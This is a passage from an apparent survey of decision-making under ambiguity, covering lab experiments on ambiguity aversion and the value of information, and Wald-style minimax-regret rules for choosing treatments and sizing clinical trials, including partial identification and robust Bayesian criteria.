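The table shows how the message changed the value subjects placed on the bet. It leaves out two subjects who repeatedly gave clearly mistaken answers.

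| Attitude to ambiguity | Subjects | Value fell | Value unchanged | Value rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Only a minority of the ambiguity-averse subjects reacted as the theory predicts. When asked directly what the message was worth, 51 per cent of them gave it no value and 37 per cent gave it a negative value. Once the analysis excluded two subjects with extreme answers, those who were more averse to ambiguity did not react more strongly.

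Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. Subjects may keep to the best plan they could have made before the message, as Hanany and Klibanoff describe. A plan to bet on red regardless of the message wins exactly half the time, however unreliable the message is. Or subjects may generally use full Bayesian updating but disregard messages that would make them worse off. Both explanations predict that ambiguity-averse subjects will not change their valuations, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

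This result appears to conflict with the Rotterdam result, where most of the ambiguity-averse subjects with a blue and yellow plan gave it up. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In Princeton, a subject could carry out the best plan just by ignoring the message. In Rotterdam, a bet on blue for odd cards was safe only when combined with a bet on yellow for even cards, so a subject who heard "odd" had to keep in mind the yellow bet, which could no longer win.

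Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, studied information that is helpful but hard to weigh. Their urn held either nine red balls and one black or the reverse, with equal chances, and a correct bet on the colour of a ball from it paid $20. Subjects stated what known chance of winning $20 they considered as good as the bet. They then did so again for each possible colour of a ball drawn from a second urn, which held the contents of the first plus equal numbers of red and black balls.

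One group knew that the experimenters had added five balls of each colour. If a ball from the second urn is red, Bayes's theorem raises the probability of red in the first urn from 0.5 to 0.66. The other group knew only that the experimenters had added either none or 45 of each. The same signal raises the probability to 0.82 if they added none and to 0.53 if they added 45 of each. For a Bayesian in either group, the average of the values after the two signals equals the value before them.

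Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 subjects and analysed the 129 whose answers were orderly. The average was within 2.5 percentage points of the earlier value for 50 per cent of subjects with the clear signal and 32 per cent with the ambiguous one. The share whose average was too low, as expected of someone who dislikes ambiguous signals, rose from 20 to 32 per cent.

To limit hedging, the experimenters stated the odds for the contents of the first urn and let subjects choose which colour to bet on. Subjects could still have hedged between their answers for the two signals, but that would have made them look more Bayesian. The experiment does not test whether people keep to a plan, because subjects did not know about the signal when they first valued the bet.

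Half of the first group departed from Bayes's theorem although they knew all the odds. In both groups, such departures were more common among people who undervalued or overvalued the original bet, which had two stages and an overall chance of winning of exactly one half. Some apparent aversion to ambiguity may therefore be difficulty with odds that come in stages. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) also studied messages of uncertain reliability. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, its subjects reacted similarly whether the reliability was ambiguous or had known odds in two stages.

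### Giving up 50 cents to bet without information

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, found that 62 per cent of their participants accepted a lower payment to bet without information, which a Bayesian would never do. The urn held 21 balls: five green balls marked 1, five blue balls marked 2, and eleven that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. One bet paid €10 if the ball drawn was marked 3 or 4 and €4 otherwise, so exactly 11 of the balls paid €10.

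Knowing the ball's colour makes this bet less attractive. If the ball is green, its number must be 1 or 3, and the chance that it is 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16. Participants first chose, without knowing the colour, between this bet and the opposite one, which paid €10 for 1 or 2. They then made the same choice for a ball from an identical urn after learning the ball's colour, with every payoff €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets they preferred. Someone who judges bets by their lowest expected payoff would value the bet on 3 or 4 at €7.14 without the information, but would value the better of the two bets at only €6.38 with it, even including the extra €0.50.

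The participants had already heard the colour when they made the final choice, so they did not refuse to learn it. Kops and Pasichnichenko infer that the information had a negative value by assuming that participants held the same beliefs about both urns. The final choice also resembles Ellsberg's, since it is between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, so it is unsurprising that participants whose choices implied a negative value also tended to be ambiguity-averse.

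In the later version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops attribute the negative value to information that makes hedging impossible. Neither a dislike of complexity nor messages of ambiguous reliability reproduced the effect. This agrees with the Princeton result, where most ambiguity-averse subjects did not assign a negative value to the unreliable message.

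### Do Ellsberg's choices show aversion to ambiguity?

All these experiments except the one on hard-to-interpret signals classify people by their choices between known and unknown odds, and those choices may not measure what the theories assume. Suppose a subject draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the colours match. If half the balls are red, she wins half the time. With any other mix she wins more often, for example 58 per cent of the time if 30 per cent are red. An urn with an unknown mix is therefore at least as good as one with equal numbers, even in the worst case. Yet in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), Jabarian and Lazarus report that 55 per cent of their subjects bet on the urn with equal numbers. They conclude that the standard models of ambiguity aversion probably don't best explain even Ellsberg's original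 choices.

Ambiguity aversion may also come from a habit of wariness towards people who may know more, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested. In a typical experiment, somebody else knows what is in the urn. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* describes an experiment in which nobody knew the odds, and subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. The Rotterdam experimenters tried to reduce suspicion by letting subjects choose their own winning colours.

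The conflict between planning and acting may also affect fewer people than Ellsberg's majority suggests. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026) tested all the axioms behind Savage's theory in experiments at Berkeley and Los Angeles. They found that individual choices fit expected utility as well when the probabilities are unknown as when they are known. Other models still have more room to improve on expected utility when the probabilities are unknown, and how well each model fits varies considerably from person to person. In Mannheim 38 per cent of subjects were neutral towards ambiguity, as were 42 per cent in Rotterdam. In both cities, about two thirds of these subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

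## Wald's theory in treatment choice, 2004 to 2026

Wald's theory is about how people should choose under ambiguity, whereas laboratory experiments describe what they do. Economists had an early chance to adopt the theory in 1944, when Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who went hiking with Wald during the war, recommended that forecasters compare prediction formulas by their risk. But he warned that this would involve "heavy algebra", and in his own example he first estimated the unknown distribution and then predicted from the estimate. Manski writes in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that econometrics then concentrated on estimation and inference and left Wald's theory aside.

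Manski traces his own interest in Wald to his work in the 1990s on problems in which even unlimited data do not show which of two treatments is better. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, then proposed that a planner choose a treatment rule by its largest regret across states. With two treatments, the regret of a rule in a given state is

the probability of choosing the worse treatment × the welfare lost by choosing it.

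A significance test limits the probability of only one of the two possible errors, and it does not account for how much harm either error would do. A planner who considers regret accepts a higher probability of error when the treatments are nearly equal, because choosing the wrong one then does little harm.

Savage's objection to Wald's criterion applies here too. If the planner rules nothing out, it is possible that nobody recovers under either treatment. Every rule then has a minimum welfare of zero, so maximin ranks them all equally.

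### Choosing the treatment with the better average

Under the *empirical success rule*, the planner gives everyone the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial. Manski derived a limit on its regret that holds in every state. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the trial has n patients on each treatment, the maximum regret is at most

1/√(2en), or about 0.43/√n,

where e is about 2.718. With 100 patients on each treatment, the limit is 4.3 cures per 100 patients.

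Manski used limits like this to decide which patient characteristics a planner should consider. Suppose half the patients are men and half are women. If the planner chooses one treatment for everyone, her regret is 0.5 in a state where one treatment cures all the men and none of the women and the other does the reverse. If she chooses separately for each sex, the limit is 0.43 even when the trial has only one man and one woman on each treatment. By this criterion, four trial patients are enough to justify separate choices. In the working-paper version of *Statistical treatment rules for heterogeneous populations*, Manski (2003) concluded that researchers used such characteristics too conservatively.

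Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, replaced the limits with exact results for two treatments. When the trial gives each treatment to the same number of patients and the outcome is cure or no cure, the empirical success rule minimises maximum regret, with a fair coin to settle ties. (If outcomes lie on a scale, the planner first converts each one by lottery, so that an outcome of 0.7 counts as a cure with probability 0.7.)

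When a coin toss assigns each patient to a treatment, the groups may differ in size, and the best rule works like a vote. A patient counts as a vote for the innovation if it cured him or if the standard treatment failed to, and otherwise as a vote for the standard treatment. The planner adopts the treatment with more votes and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Suppose the innovation cures six of eight patients and the standard treatment cures both of the other two. The planner would then adopt the innovation by six votes to four, whereas the empirical success rule would select the standard treatment because its cure rate is 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the innovation.

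All votes have equal weight because of the least favourable prior. Under this prior, one treatment cures a fraction a of patients and the other a fraction 1 − a, and either treatment is equally likely to be the better one. A cure on the innovation and a failure on the standard treatment are therefore equally strong evidence for the innovation.

The voting rule is best for a planner who does not yet know how the coins will land. Suppose all ten patients get the innovation and it cures seven. The planner adopts it by a vote of seven to three. But for a trial designed to test only one of the two treatments, *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) gives a different rule, under which the planner adopts the tested treatment with a probability equal to the share of patients cured, here 0.7. In such a trial with ten patients, that rule has a maximum regret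 of 0.25, compared with 0.29 for majority voting. The planner therefore has to decide whether to treat the coin tosses as fixed, as Cox advised in his example of the two instruments.

Stoye showed that if the planner puts no restriction on how a patient characteristic affects outcomes, minimax regret requires her to choose for each group using only that group's data. The finer the groups, the fewer trial patients each one contains. With a continuous characteristic, such as exact body weight, virtually no future patient matches anyone in the trial. The minimax-regret rule is then to ignore the data and toss a coin, even if the innovation did far better among 10,000 trial patients. Tossing a coin has a maximum regret of 0.5, compared with about 1 for following the trial, because the innovation might help only people with exactly the trial patients' weights and fail everyone else, whom the standard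 treatment would cure.

### A significance test compared with the sign of the estimate

Suppose a trial yields an estimate of how much better the innovation is than the standard treatment, and the estimate is normally distributed around the true difference D with a known standard error s. Hirano and Porter (2009), in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*, developed large-sample approximations that reduce many treatment problems to this simple form.

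One planner adopts the innovation whenever the estimate is positive. Another adopts it only if a one-sided 5 per cent test rejects the hypothesis that the innovation is no better, which requires an estimate above 1.645s. The table gives each planner's error probabilities and regret.

| True difference D | Error, sign of estimate | Regret | Error, 5% test | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75s | 23% | 0.17s | 0.8% | 0.006s |
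| −0.41s | 34% | 0.14s | 2% | 0.008s |
| 0.75s | 23% | 0.17s | 81% | 0.61s |
| 1.46s | 7% | 0.11s | 57% | 0.84s |
| 3s | 0.1% | 0.004s | 9% | 0.26s |

Regret is low when D is close to zero, because an error does little harm, and when D is very large, because an error is unlikely. The first planner's regret peaks at 0.17s, when the innovation is 0.75s better or worse. The second planner's regret peaks at 0.84s, when the innovation is 1.46s better and she still rejects it more than half the time.

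No rule has a maximum regret below 0.17s. A least favourable prior shows this, as in the two-state example. If D is equally likely to be 0.75s or −0.75s, the best rule follows the sign of the estimate, and its average regret is 0.17s. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes this as a common result for normal errors.

The test has a higher maximum regret but protects much better against a harmful innovation. When the innovation is worse than the standard treatment, the second planner's regret never exceeds 0.008s, about a twentieth of the first planner's maximum in that case. She would choose this test by minimax regret if she thought a cure lost by wrongly adopting the innovation mattered about 100 times as much as one lost by wrongly keeping the standard treatment.

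With 100 patients on each treatment and cure rates near one half, s is about 7 percentage points. The first planner's maximum regret is 1.2 cures per 100 patients, and the second's is 5.9. Because s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, the second planner would need about 24 times as many patients to match the first. For trials with two possible outcomes, Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, similarly gives about 5 times the regret, and so about 25 times the sample.

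### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers usually set the size of a trial with a power calculation. They fix the type I error rate at 5 per cent, name a difference that would matter to patients, and enrol enough people to have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, proposed instead to enrol enough patients to keep maximum regret below a chosen amount ε. A rule with maximum regret below ε is *ε-optimal*, because its average welfare in every state is within ε of the best possible.

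The next table shows how many patients each treatment needs when the outcome is cure or no cure. The first column of sample sizes uses Manski's limit, which holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1. The other two columns use the normal approximation.

| Maximum regret ε | Empirical success, Manski's limit | Empirical success, normal | 5% test, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,840 | 145 | 3,504 |
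| 0.03 | 205 | 17 | 390 |
| 0.05 | 74 | 6 | 141 |

Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε equal to the smallest difference that doctors consider meaningful. One trial of an ointment against infection used 5 percentage points. With that value, six patients on each treatment would be enough. In the worst case, the treatments would truly differ by about 22 points and the planner would choose the worse one 23 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a smaller ε, which the theory does not supply. Power calculations have the same weakness, and Tetenov mentions a suspicion that researchers often pick the "important" difference to justify a sample size they already had in mind.

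*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) applies the method to MSLT-II, a trial of melanoma patients whose cancer had reached a lymph node. Doctors removed the remaining nearby nodes of 971 patients and monitored those of another 968 by ultrasound. The surgery can cause lymphedema, a chronic swelling, which the analysis counts as a loss equal to a fifth of the value of surviving three years. The investigators had accepted a 17 per cent chance of missing a 5-point difference in survival, which implies a tolerable regret, ε, of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. For this ε, the analysis finds that 244 patients on each treatment would have been enough.

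The normal example leads to the same number. Welfare under monitoring is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. Welfare after surgery ranges from −0.2 to 1, so its variance is at most 0.36. A maximum regret of 0.0085 requires a standard error of 0.0085/0.17 = 0.05, and

(0.25 + 0.36)/0.05² = 244.

The larger trial would not have met this standard if doctors had relied on its significance test. The trial was planned with 1,925 patients and 83 per cent power to detect a difference of 5 points, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the true difference in survival were 2.8 points, the test would miss it about 62 per cent of the time. The regret would then be about 0.0176, twice the 0.0085 that the investigators' figures imply, because they considered only a difference of 5 points.

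The proposal is meant only for trials that help doctors choose between treatments already in use. A drug regulator also has to consider how companies will respond to its rule. If it approved every drug with a positive estimate, useless drugs would pass half the time, and a company might profit from testing many of them.

The empirical success rule also works unchanged for several treatments, which statisticians have no agreed way to test at once. With four treatments and an ε of 0.05, 555 patients per treatment are enough by Tetenov's formula. When a planner chooses separately for several groups of patients and wants to limit the overall regret, the best sample size for each group is proportional to the two-thirds power of its share of the population, so a group eight times as large as another should have only four times as many trial patients. *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized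 Experiments* derives the same power, with an adjustment for how much outcomes vary within each group.

### Acting as if an estimate were true

A planner who follows the empirical success rule acts as if the cure rates in the trial were the true ones. Manski calls this *as-if optimisation*. A researcher specifies a model, estimates its unknown quantities, and takes the action that would be best if the estimates were exact. The practice suits settings where researchers publish estimates and planners never see the data. Researchers usually justify it by proving that, if the model is correct, the estimate approaches the truth as the sample grows.

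Manski objects that such a proof does not show a planner how well she will do with the sample she has. Estimating and then acting on the estimate is itself a decision function, so she can work out its risk or regret in every state, and she has to include states in which the model is wrong. The statistician George Box said that all models are wrong but some are useful. For Manski, a model is useful for a particular decision if the rule based on it performs acceptably across all the states the planner considers possible.

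Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) studies a clinician who should treat a patient aggressively only if the probability of illness exceeds a threshold. She can estimate that probability from past patients exactly like hers or from a larger group of roughly similar ones. Suppose the threshold is one half, and she has data on 25 exactly similar patients and 400 roughly similar ones. Her loss from a wrong choice is the distance between the true probability and the threshold. The table uses the normal approximation.

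| How far the 400 may differ from her patient | Maximum regret, 25 patients | Maximum regret, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Up to 2 points | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| Up to 10 points | 0.017 | 0.063 |

If she considers only states in which her model is right and the two groups have the same probability of illness, the larger group looks four times better. If she thinks the probabilities could differ by 10 points, the larger group is nearly four times worse. The two groups are equally good if the probabilities could differ by about 3.4 points. More data from the larger group would not remove this problem, because the error comes from using the wrong patients.

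Manski contrasts this analysis with the usual practice in computer science, where researchers fit an algorithm to a training sample and check its predictions on a test sample. They judge one fitted algorithm, while Wald averaged a method's performance over all the training samples that could have occurred. Manski argues that a result on one test sample cannot support conclusions beyond that test. This seems too strong when the test sample is a large random draw from the patients whom doctors will treat. The result then shows how well the fitted algorithm works in the true state, which nobody can learn from a table of risks in hypothetical states. It shows much less about whether the same method would work with new training data, and nothing about patients unlike those in the test.

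### Measuring more than the average loss

Wald summarised a rule's performance in each state by its average loss. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to consider only the average, and compare the whole distribution of losses across samples. One rule *stochastically dominates* another in a state if its loss is never more likely than the other's to exceed any given amount, and is less likely to exceed at least one amount.

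Suppose that in every state rule A always loses 4, while rule B loses 0 or 10 with equal probability. Wald would discard B because its average loss is higher. Manski and Tetenov would keep it because it is more likely to lose nothing. Their version of admissibility therefore eliminates fewer rules. In a choice between two treatments, however, the two versions agree, because only two losses are possible in any given state and the probability of error determines the whole distribution of losses.

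A planner still has to choose among the admissible rules, and her choice can depend on which measure of regret she uses. In the normal example, if she follows the sign of the estimate, she is wrong less than half the time whenever the treatments differ, so her median regret is zero in every state. With the 5 per cent test, median regret can be as high as 1.64s. The 95th percentile of regret can reach 1.64s under the sign rule, whichever treatment is better. Under the test, it is zero when the innovation is worse and as high as 3.29s when the innovation is better. A planner concerned only with rare, large losses from bad innovations could therefore defend the test.

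In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022), Kitagawa and colleagues minimise the average of squared regret, which gives more weight to large losses. The best rules then split the population between treatments. For example, if the innovation must be either better or worse by the same known amount, the fraction of patients who should get it equals the posterior probability that it is better. In the normal example, the minimax rule gives the innovation to about 62 per cent of patients if the estimate is 0.2s and about 92 per cent if it is s. A planner who follows the sign of the estimate would give it to everyone in both cases. Law or custom may rule out splitting the population by requiring doctors to treat similar patients alike.

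### Doubt about the sampling distribution

All these calculations assume that the planner knows how likely each trial result is in each state of the world. Adusumilli (2026) drops this assumption in *You've Got to Be Efficient*. In his example, Alice must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States, but the company tested it only in Pennsylvania. She has no prior for the drug's national effect, and she does not know how closely the effect in Pennsylvania matches it.

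She starts with a reference model in which the two effects are the same, and combines it with every possible prior. She then allows the distribution of the data to depart from the model by a limited amount, measured by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Finally, she picks the rule with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. Adusumilli proves that this is the same as ordinary minimax under the reference model with an exponential function of the loss. In the notation used earlier, she minimises

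the maximum over s of E_s[exp(L(s, d(X))/λ)].

The decision maker uses a smaller λ to allow larger departures from the model. The *exponential tilting* of the loss gives large losses more weight. If she has no doubt about the model, the criterion becomes Wald's.

Doubt can change the best rule in a small problem. The health planner's regret is 20 cures per 100 patients if she misses a good innovation and 10 if she adopts a bad one. With λ equal to 10, tilting raises the ratio of the first regret to the second from 2 to 3.7. If she has no doubt, her minimax-regret plan is to adopt the innovation after a favourable report and to adopt it with probability 0.09 after an unfavourable one. Doubt raises that probability to 0.31.

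Adusumilli finds, however, that in large trials the best treatment rule stays the same no matter how much the planner doubts the model. In the normal example with λ equal to s, the worst difference moves from 0.75s to about 1.04s. It moves equally far on the positive and negative sides, so the planner should still follow the sign of the estimate. The result relies on this symmetry. If Alice had reason to think Pennsylvania's hospitals get unusually good results from the drug, her doubt would no longer be symmetric, and she would want to correct for the bias.

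### Which states to admit

Minimax regret can depend heavily on states that hardly anyone believes in. The figure of 244 patients for MSLT-II is large enough to guard against a state in which about half of the patients die within three years and, after surgery, lymphedema occurs in everyone who dies and in no one who survives. Tetenov calls it "unduly conservative" to admit every possible distribution when the planner has credible knowledge about the treatments. Using that knowledge to rule out states can only reduce the sample she needs.

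What the planner rules out before the trial can also reverse her choice. Suppose that in the normal example she is sure the innovation is at most 0.1s worse than the standard treatment. If she always adopts it, her maximum regret is 0.1s. If she follows the sign of the estimate, it is still 0.17s. She should therefore ignore the trial and adopt the innovation. The coin toss for patients of different weights arises for the opposite reason, because she rules out too little. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, returned to that problem with a limit on how much a characteristic can affect outcomes.

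A Bayesian can object that the planner must either leave a barely credible state off the list of states or give it as much influence as the most likely one. Choosing a list is a coarser judgement than choosing a prior, but it requires less from a planner who cannot say how likely each state is.

### The difficulty of computation

The heavy algebra that worried Haavelmo is still a problem. In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski breaks Wald's problem into three nested calculations. The planner averages a rule's welfare over all samples in one state, repeats this for every state to find the worst, and repeats both steps for every rule. A computer can do the first step by drawing thousands of artificial samples. For the second, researchers usually check a finite grid of states, which can miss the worst one and understate the maximum regret.

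The third step is usually the hardest. A trial with 100 patients on each of two treatments has 10,201 possible results if the outcome is cure or no cure. Even without lotteries, the number of possible rules has more than 3,000 digits. Exact formulas exist for any number of treatments when the groups are the same size. When a trial's design fixes groups of unequal size, *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* reports that nobody has found a general formula, even for two treatments. Its method approximates the answer by having a computer play Wald's game against nature many times, with each side responding to the other's past choices.

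Most applied work avoids the third step by taking a simple rule, such as empirical success, and calculating its maximum regret. The planner then knows how much she could lose on average in the worst state, but not whether a more complicated rule would do better.

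## When unlimited data leave several states possible, 2012 to 2026

A larger trial lowers the planner's regret when her uncertainty comes from having too few patients, but not when it comes from differences between the trial patients and the people she has to treat. Suppose a trial enrols only volunteers and finds a *trial effect* of 4 percentage points, meaning that the innovation cures 4 more of them in 100 than the standard treatment does. The planner believes that the *target effect*, the corresponding difference among her own patients, could be up to 10 points higher or lower. Even if she knew the trial effect exactly, the target effect could be anything from −6 to 14 points, so she would not know which treatment was better for her patients.

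The target effect is then *partially identified*, and the range from −6 to 14 is its *identified set*. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identification" in 1949 to separate the problems caused by a finite sample from those that would remain even with unlimited data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes that the second kind often domin

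ates. Researchers can remove these problems by assuming, for example, that the trial effect holds everywhere, which Manski calls "wishful extrapolation" when nothing supports the assumption.

### Before and after learning the distribution

In his paper on identification, Manski imagines a planner who learns the whole distribution of the data. She can choose an action after learning it, considering only the states consistent with it, or decide beforehand how she would respond to each distribution she might learn. If each distribution leaves only one state possible, she picks the best action for that state either way, whether she uses a prior, maximin or minimax regret.

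If several states remain, she needs a criterion. Suppose she can give the innovation to a share δ of her patients and the standard treatment to the rest. Let M_b be the most by which the innovation could be better, and M_a the most by which the standard treatment could be better. In the worst state for the standard treatment, her regret is (1 − δ) × M_b. In the worst state for the innovation, it is δ × M_a. As δ rises, the first of these amounts falls and the other rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

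(1 − δ) × M_b = δ × M_a, so δ = M_b / (M_a + M_b).

Her maximum regret is then M_a × M_b / (M_a + M_b). With a trial effect of 4, M_b is 14 and M_a is 6. She gives the innovation to 14/20, or 70 per cent, of her patients, and her maximum regret is 4.2 cures per 100. If she had to treat everyone alike, she would adopt the innovation, and her maximum regret would be 6 per 100.

She could also use a lottery that gives everyone the innovation with probability 0.7. The expected regret is the same as when she splits the patients, but the lottery might leave her 14 cures short, while splitting leaves her at most 4.2 short. Manski points out that the planner can use a sample from a distribution she already knows as the random draw, even though she learns nothing new about the state from it.

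A Bayesian gains nothing from either method. Her average welfare is linear in δ, so it is highest at δ = 0 or 1 unless she thinks the treatments are equally good on average. Splitting helps under minimax regret because the worst state changes with δ. If most patients get the standard treatment, the worst state is one in which the innovation is much better, and the reverse holds if most get the innovation. Maximin often gives no reason to split. A maximin planner who is sure of the standard treatment's cure rate gives everyone that treatment, because the innovation could do worse.

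When the planner learns the distribution completely, she can wait until she knows the trial effect to choose a share and still follow one of the best plans. This is because her regret in any state depends only on the share she chose for that state's trial effect. Other plans may be equally good, because a plan's maximum regret depends only on the trial effect where she does worst. If the trial effect could be anything, she does worst at a trial effect of 0, where no share can bring her maximum regret below 5. A plan can then use any share from 64 to 83 per cent at a trial effect of 4 without raising the maximum above 5, but once she knows that the trial effect is 4, only 70 per cent is best.

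In practice she has only an estimate of the trial effect, and the same estimate can arise from different trial effects. She then has to combine what she can learn from the data about the trial effect with the uncertainty about the target that more such data can never remove.

### One prior for what the data reveal

Suppose two Bayesians both learn that the trial effect is 4. One expected the innovation to work 3 points less well on the target patients than on the volunteers, so she adopts it. The other expected a difference of 6 points, so she keeps the standard treatment. More trial data would not reduce their disagreement, because the trial contains no information about how much the effect differs between the two groups.

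*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) calls such a belief an "unrevisable prior". Its method uses a single prior for the quantities the data can reveal, here the trial effect. For the target effect given the trial effect, it allows every prior that stays within the identified set. Bayes's theorem updates the prior for the trial effect but leaves these other priors unchanged. As the trial grows, the planner's range for the average target effect approaches the interval from −6 to 14. A Bayesian with one prior ends up at a single point in that interval, determined by her unrevisable prior.

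This "full ambiguity" may go too far. It includes a prior under which the volunteers' results are certain to be 10 points too optimistic, and gives it as much weight as any milder view. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, start from a benchmark prior for the part the data cannot reveal, and admit only priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. They still use one prior for the part the data can reveal, so all the priors in the set give the observed data the same probability. The worst case therefore cannot come from a prior that fits the data badly. For the same reason, full Bayesian updating and maximum likelihood updating, which Cohen and her colleagues compared in the laboratory, give the same result.

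### Who plans and who waits

A researcher with such a set of priors has to decide whether to apply the worst case to the whole rule before seeing the data (ex ante gamma-minimax) or to each action after seeing them (conditional gamma-minimax). According to Lim, Chamberlain in 2000 and Armstrong and colleagues in 2022 used the ex ante criterion, while Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig used the conditional one. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) also uses the conditional criterion, to derive a rule for a central bank choosing a path for interest rates when its data do not determine how the economy will respond.

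Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, describe a trade-off between the ex ante and conditional criteria. An ex ante rule is admissible under standard conditions, but it is hard to find except in simple models. The conditional criterion only requires a researcher to find one action for the data she has, but the resulting rule may not be admissible.

Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, show that the conditional approach can be used in practice. They consider whether to offer a job-training programme to young men or young women in Germany in 2010, using 14 randomised trials from various countries. Each trial gives a range for the effect in Germany, and the range is wider the more the trial's participants and economy differed from the German case. The true effect must lie in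 all 14 ranges. A computer draws thousands of sets of trial effects that are plausible given the estimates, and for each set it finds the maximum regret of offering the programme and of not offering it. It then averages each option's maximum regret over the draws and picks the option with the lower average. For some groups the choice differs from the one a planner would make if they treated the 14 estimates as exact.

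For each possible set of trial effects, the method finds the worst case over the true effects consistent with them, then averages these worst cases over the trial effects. Christensen and colleagues justify this order with a version of Wald's game in which nature chooses the true effect after seeing both the data and the trial effects.

### The same priors, two different shares

Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, worked out exactly when the two criteria disagree for a simple prior of the Giacomini and Kitagawa type. The planner judges her choices by regret. She thinks the trial effect is equally likely to be a given positive number or its negative, and she places no restriction on the target effect within its identified set.

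Suppose the two possible trial effects are 4 and −4, the target effect can differ from the trial effect by up to 10, and the trial gives a normal estimate with a standard error of 4. The estimate then has the same sign as the trial effect 84 per cent of the time. The table compares three rules. The fourth column gives the maximum expected regret of each rule as a whole. For the last column, the planner finds the maximum expected regret separately after each estimate and then averages over the estimates.

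| Rule | Share given innovation, positive estimate | Share given innovation, negative estimate | Worst case for whole rule | Average of worst cases after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 79% | 21% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Conditional | 70% | 30% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Follow the sign | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 7.3 |

If she knew that the trial effect was 4, she would give the innovation to 70 per cent of patients. Under the conditional criterion, she uses that share whenever the estimate is positive. But a trial effect of 4 produces a negative estimate 16 per cent of the time, and she then gives the innovation to only 30 per cent. Her average share over all estimates is about 64 per cent, which is too low. The ex ante rule raises the share after a positive estimate to 79 per cent, so that the average is exactly 70. Its worst case is 4.2, as low as if she had known the trial effect.

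Once she has a positive estimate, she no longer wants the correction, because it makes up for what she would have done after a negative one. She would rather use 70 per cent.

The conditional rule splits the patients even though the planner chooses it after seeing the data. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues consider this the more surprising result, since a Bayesian choosing at that point has no need to split. They prove that the conditional rule is unique and always splits when the sign of the target effect would be unclear even if the trial effect were known. The two criteria also disagree in that case. If the target effect could differ from the trial effect by at most 3 points, a trial effect of 4 would mean the target effect is positive, and under both criteria the planner would follow the sign.

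More data can narrow or widen the difference between the ex ante and conditional criteria. With a standard error of 2 instead of 4, the ex ante share after a positive estimate falls from 79 to 71 per cent, close to the conditional 70. But the difference can widen if the planner must treat everyone alike and adopts the innovation whenever the estimate is above some cut-off. The conditional cut-off is always zero. The ex ante cut-off is also zero in a small trial, but in larger trials it is 1.9 with a standard error of 4 and about 3 with a standard error of 2. (Cut-offs of −1.9 and −3 do equally well.) With a cut-off of 1.9, a trial effect of 4 leads to adoption 70 per cent of the time, so the noise in the estimate randomises the decision as a lottery would. Nothing in the problem favours either treatment, and Aradillas Fernández and colleagues found the non-zero cut-off surprising.

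They did not recommend either criterion.

### Beliefs that enter through the conditional criterion

Lim, whose latest version dates from November 2026, does make a recommendation. He first asks what prior beliefs would make someone's best worst-case plan consist of the conditional choices. He assumes that the overall probability of each possible sample is the same under all her priors, as in Giacomini and Kitagawa's method.

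The rectangular hull of the decision maker's original joint beliefs about the state and the sample adds combinations in which her posterior after one sample comes from one prior and her posterior after another sample comes from a different prior. Ex ante gamma-minimax over this larger set gives the same actions as conditional gamma-minimax over the original priors.

An example shows the effect the mixtures can have. A policy's effect in a study was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of the study effect. The target effect therefore lies between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. The planner can approve the policy, for a loss equal to minus the target effect, or reject it, for a loss of zero. She sees a signal that correctly indicates the sign of the study effect with probability p of at least one half.

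Suppose she also believes that the difference between the target and study effects averages zero. Then if the average target effect is t when the study effect is 2, it must be −t when the study effect is −2. She has no view about where t lies between 1 and 3.

Consider the rule "always approve":

1. Before the signal, its expected loss is 0 under every one of her priors, because t and −t cancel out.
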